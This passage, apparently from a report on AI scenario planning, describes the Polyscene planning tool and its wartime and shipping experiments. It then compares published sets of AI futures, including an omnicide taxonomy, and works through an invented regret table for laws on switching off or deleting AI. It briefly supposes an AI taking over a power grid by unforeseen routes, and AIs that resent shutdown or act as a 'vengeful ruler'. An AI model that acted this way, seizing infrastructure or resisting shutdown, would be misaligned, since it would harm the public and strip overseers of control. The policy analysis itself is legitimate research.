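These methods choose among end states, so someone still has to work out how the world could reach each one. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that searches for whole sequences of events. It uses automated planning, a branch of computer science concerned with finding series of actions that lead from one state to another.

The analyst gives the program a list of facts that can change, the possible events, and the conditions each event requires. The analyst also specifies what each actor wants, what the organisation is concerned about, what it expects to happen, and which variables, called drivers, distinguish one scenario from another. The last input is a budget, which is the largest number of events a scenario may contain. The program then does the following:

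1. It starts from the present situation and searches all sequences of permitted events within the budget.
2. It rejects any sequence that contains a contradiction, that leaves the organisation's concerns unchanged, or that ends with the drivers as the organisation expected.
3. It also rejects sequences that make little sense as stories. An actor's move has to serve its own aims, answer another actor's move, or prepare for a later move that does one of these. Events also have to connect with one another.
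4. It returns one sequence for each combination of final driver values that remains.

The program measures diversity by the number of these combinations. Two stories with the same ending count as one scenario, however different their plots are.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil exporters stay united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. If a sequence can contain at most three events, there are 14 possible sequences, including one in which nothing happens, but only two pass all the tests. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the exporters impose an embargo. In the other, the exporters split and the importing economy grows.

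The larger of the two main experiments covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The program started from their relations on 1 January 2021, which a script worked out mainly from news data, and could use 65 kinds of events. Each driver was whether one of the 15 pairs of countries was at war, which allows 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. With a limit of five events, the program reached eight combinations, and five pairs were at war in at least one of those eight.

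Three of those five pairs fought before 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The ten pairs that the program left at peace did not fight in that period. Someone who picked five pairs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of including all three wars. But the researchers built the model after the wars and chose which countries to include. They do not present the comparison as a standalone test.

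The other experiment covered disruptions to four shipping routes and their effects on manufacturers. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023. They did not include the production stoppages that late parts caused at some carmakers' European factories a month later, because a stoppage would have taken more than five events. For the Panama Canal, the program found that ships might take another route. It did not find that cargo might cross Panama by train, as some of the shipping company Maersk's cargo did, because the model contained no railway.

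Polyscene counts two endings as different even if they differ on only one driver, which is a less demanding measure of diversity than distance. For example, Iran is at war in six of the eight scenarios about the six countries. The program also returns every ending it can reach, and with a budget of seven events it returns eleven instead of eight. A planner who wants four scenarios would still have to select them.

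An analyst could use the program to study how an AI might take over a power grid, but would have to specify the AI's goals. The analyst could run it once for each disposition to find routes that a person might have missed. But every route would consist of events on the analyst's list, and a superintelligence might do something that nobody had thought to include, as Maersk did with a train.

### Four published sets compared

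The table below compares four sets from earlier sections: Tegmark's outcomes, Koebe and colleagues' scenarios in *How superintelligence affects human health*, the five futures by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, and Critch and Tsimerman's classes of omnicide.

| | Tegmark's twelve | Health study's four | Centre for Future Generations' five | Omnicide taxonomy's five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
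| **Method** | Author's judgement | Two-axis grid | Nine yes-or-no questions, then discussion | Tree based on who intends to kill |
| **Does AI disposition vary?** | Yes | Only through effects on health | Mainly between the two endings of Take-off | Only as intent to kill |
| **Does self-awareness vary?** | No | No | Not as a dimension | Not as a dimension |
| **Does power vary?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the stories |
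| **Does the number of AIs vary?** | Yes | No | In the stories | In the stories |
| **Time span** | Up to 10,000 years | Open | About a decade, but one ending reaches 2196 | Open |
| **Probabilities** | None | None | None | None |
| **What is missing** | Many superintelligent AIs under human control | Human extinction | Powerful free models that do little harm | Futures in which most people survive |

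Some of the gaps follow from a set's purpose. Critch and Tsimerman wanted to explain how AI could kill everyone, so it would be unfair to criticise them for leaving out good outcomes. But a reader who treated their five classes as a survey of the future would get a very gloomy picture.

More surprisingly, none of the sets distinguishes scenarios by whether the AI can feel. Tegmark's short definitions leave this open, and the Centre for Future Generations set aside even the public's belief that AI is conscious.

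There are good reasons for caution about this variable. Without a convincing test for sentience, people might never find out which scenario they were in. Adding the variable would also lengthen the sets. Tegmark would have had twenty outcomes instead of twelve if he had split each of his eight outcomes with superintelligence by whether the AI could feel.

But without this variable, a set cannot help much with decisions about how people should treat AI. Splitting just one scenario may be enough, if the AI's feelings change what people ought to do in it. A decision about two laws can illustrate this.

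### Regret in two policies

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* recommends stress-testing policies by checking how each would do in each scenario. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, has the same aim. It combines six uncertainties into five scenarios and leaves out any government intervention so that officials can add the policies they want to test. If a scenario already included an international slowdown of AI, it would be hard to find out what a slowdown changes.

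Suppose a ministry has to choose between two laws. Strict control lets owners switch off, retrain or delete an AI whenever they like, while legal protection requires them to get a court's permission first. The ministry scores each law from 0 to 100 in each scenario of the diverse set, taking into account the welfare of people and of any AI that can feel. A law's regret in a scenario is the best available score minus the law's own score. All the numbers are invented.

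| Scenario | Score of strict control | Score of legal protection | Regret of strict control | Regret of legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal tool | 90 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Friendly crowd | 30 | 85 | 55 | 0 |
| Paperclip AI | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Vengeful ruler | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | | | **55** | **20** |

Legal protection does worse with the loyal tool because engineers must wait for a judge before fixing mistakes. Strict control does badly with the friendly crowd because it lets companies delete thousands of sentient AIs that have done nothing wrong. The choice of law makes little difference once nobody can stop the AI, although strict control might have given the vengeful ruler more to resent.

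A cautious ministry might choose the law with the smaller maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret. Under this rule it would choose legal protection, whose maximum regret is 20.

Suppose the ministry's advisers had left out the friendly crowd. The largest regret of strict control would fall from 55 to 10, while that of legal protection would stay at 20, so the ministry would switch to strict control. It could not tell from the remaining three scenarios that one was missing. None of the four published sets contains a scenario like the friendly crowd.

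The result also depends on a moral judgement about whose welfare counts. If the ministry counted only people, strict control might score 85 with the friendly crowd. The regret of 55 would disappear, and strict control would again be the better choice.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which helps when nobody has good estimates but can let an unlikely scenario determine the choice. Under the invented weights, strict control gains an expected 8 points over legal protection in the loyal tool and paperclip AI scenarios (20 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.40). Legal protection gains 6 points in the other two (55 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.05), so strict control's expected score is 2 points higher. If the planner moved five percentage points of weight from the kind ruler to the friendly crowd, legal protection would score higher. A ministry should be reluctant to base a permanent law on such a small difference.

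The table is perhaps most useful for finding a better law. The ministry could let owners switch off any AI immediately, but require them to keep a copy and get a court's permission before deleting it. If this law scored 85, 75, 15 and 10 in the four scenarios, its largest regret would be only 10. Someone preparing for a single future would have less reason to look for such a compromise.

A serious limitation of a regret table is that it assumes the choice of law does not affect which scenario happens. Strict control might help engineers keep the ability to stop an AI, or it might make a friendly AI resentful. If such effects are large, the ministry also has to estimate how each law would change the chances of each scenario.

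People can also draw conclusions from what all the scenarios in a set have in common. The Centre for Future Generations' press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* argues that significant change lies ahead because it occurs in every scenario the Centre examined. Its supporting claim that even current AI systems are enough to cause such change needs separate evidence. Five scenarios that agree cannot show that a sixth is impossible, because the Centre's staff chose which five to write.

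### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

The evidence that scenario exercises improve decisions is weaker than their popularity suggests. Supporters hope the exercises will counter tunnel vision, in which people consider only familiar futures, and anchoring, in which they stay too close to their first assumption. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed, citing Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette's 2023 review of earlier reviews.

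Shell's success before the 1973 oil crisis is only one case. Organisations that run scenario exercises may also be better managed than those that don't, so a simple comparison of their results would not show what the exercises contributed.

Experiments with computer models give some support for planning for several different futures. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) had a program search for good strategies under deep uncertainty. When the search used several scenarios, chosen for both diversity and relevance to policy, it found more robust strategies and a greater variety of trade-offs than when it used a single reference scenario. However, the program considered every scenario it received, and a minister may not read them all.

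The way people select scenarios may also affect whether anyone uses them. Seeve and Vilkkumaa cite a concern that participants lose trust in scenarios from a model they cannot follow. They therefore built an interactive tool that plots the candidate configurations on a two-dimensional map to show how similar they are. A planner might reasonably accept a slightly less diverse set if the people who have to act on it understand why it contains those scenarios.

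A better test would assign people to different sets at random. For example, researchers could recruit sixty teams of officials for the version of Intelligence Rising in which a player draws the AI's disposition in secret. Before playing, half the teams would study the diverse set and half the four most probable scenarios. The researchers would need to count how often teams destroy friendly AIs as well as how often they trust hostile ones, because reading about the vengeful ruler might make officials switch off every AI.
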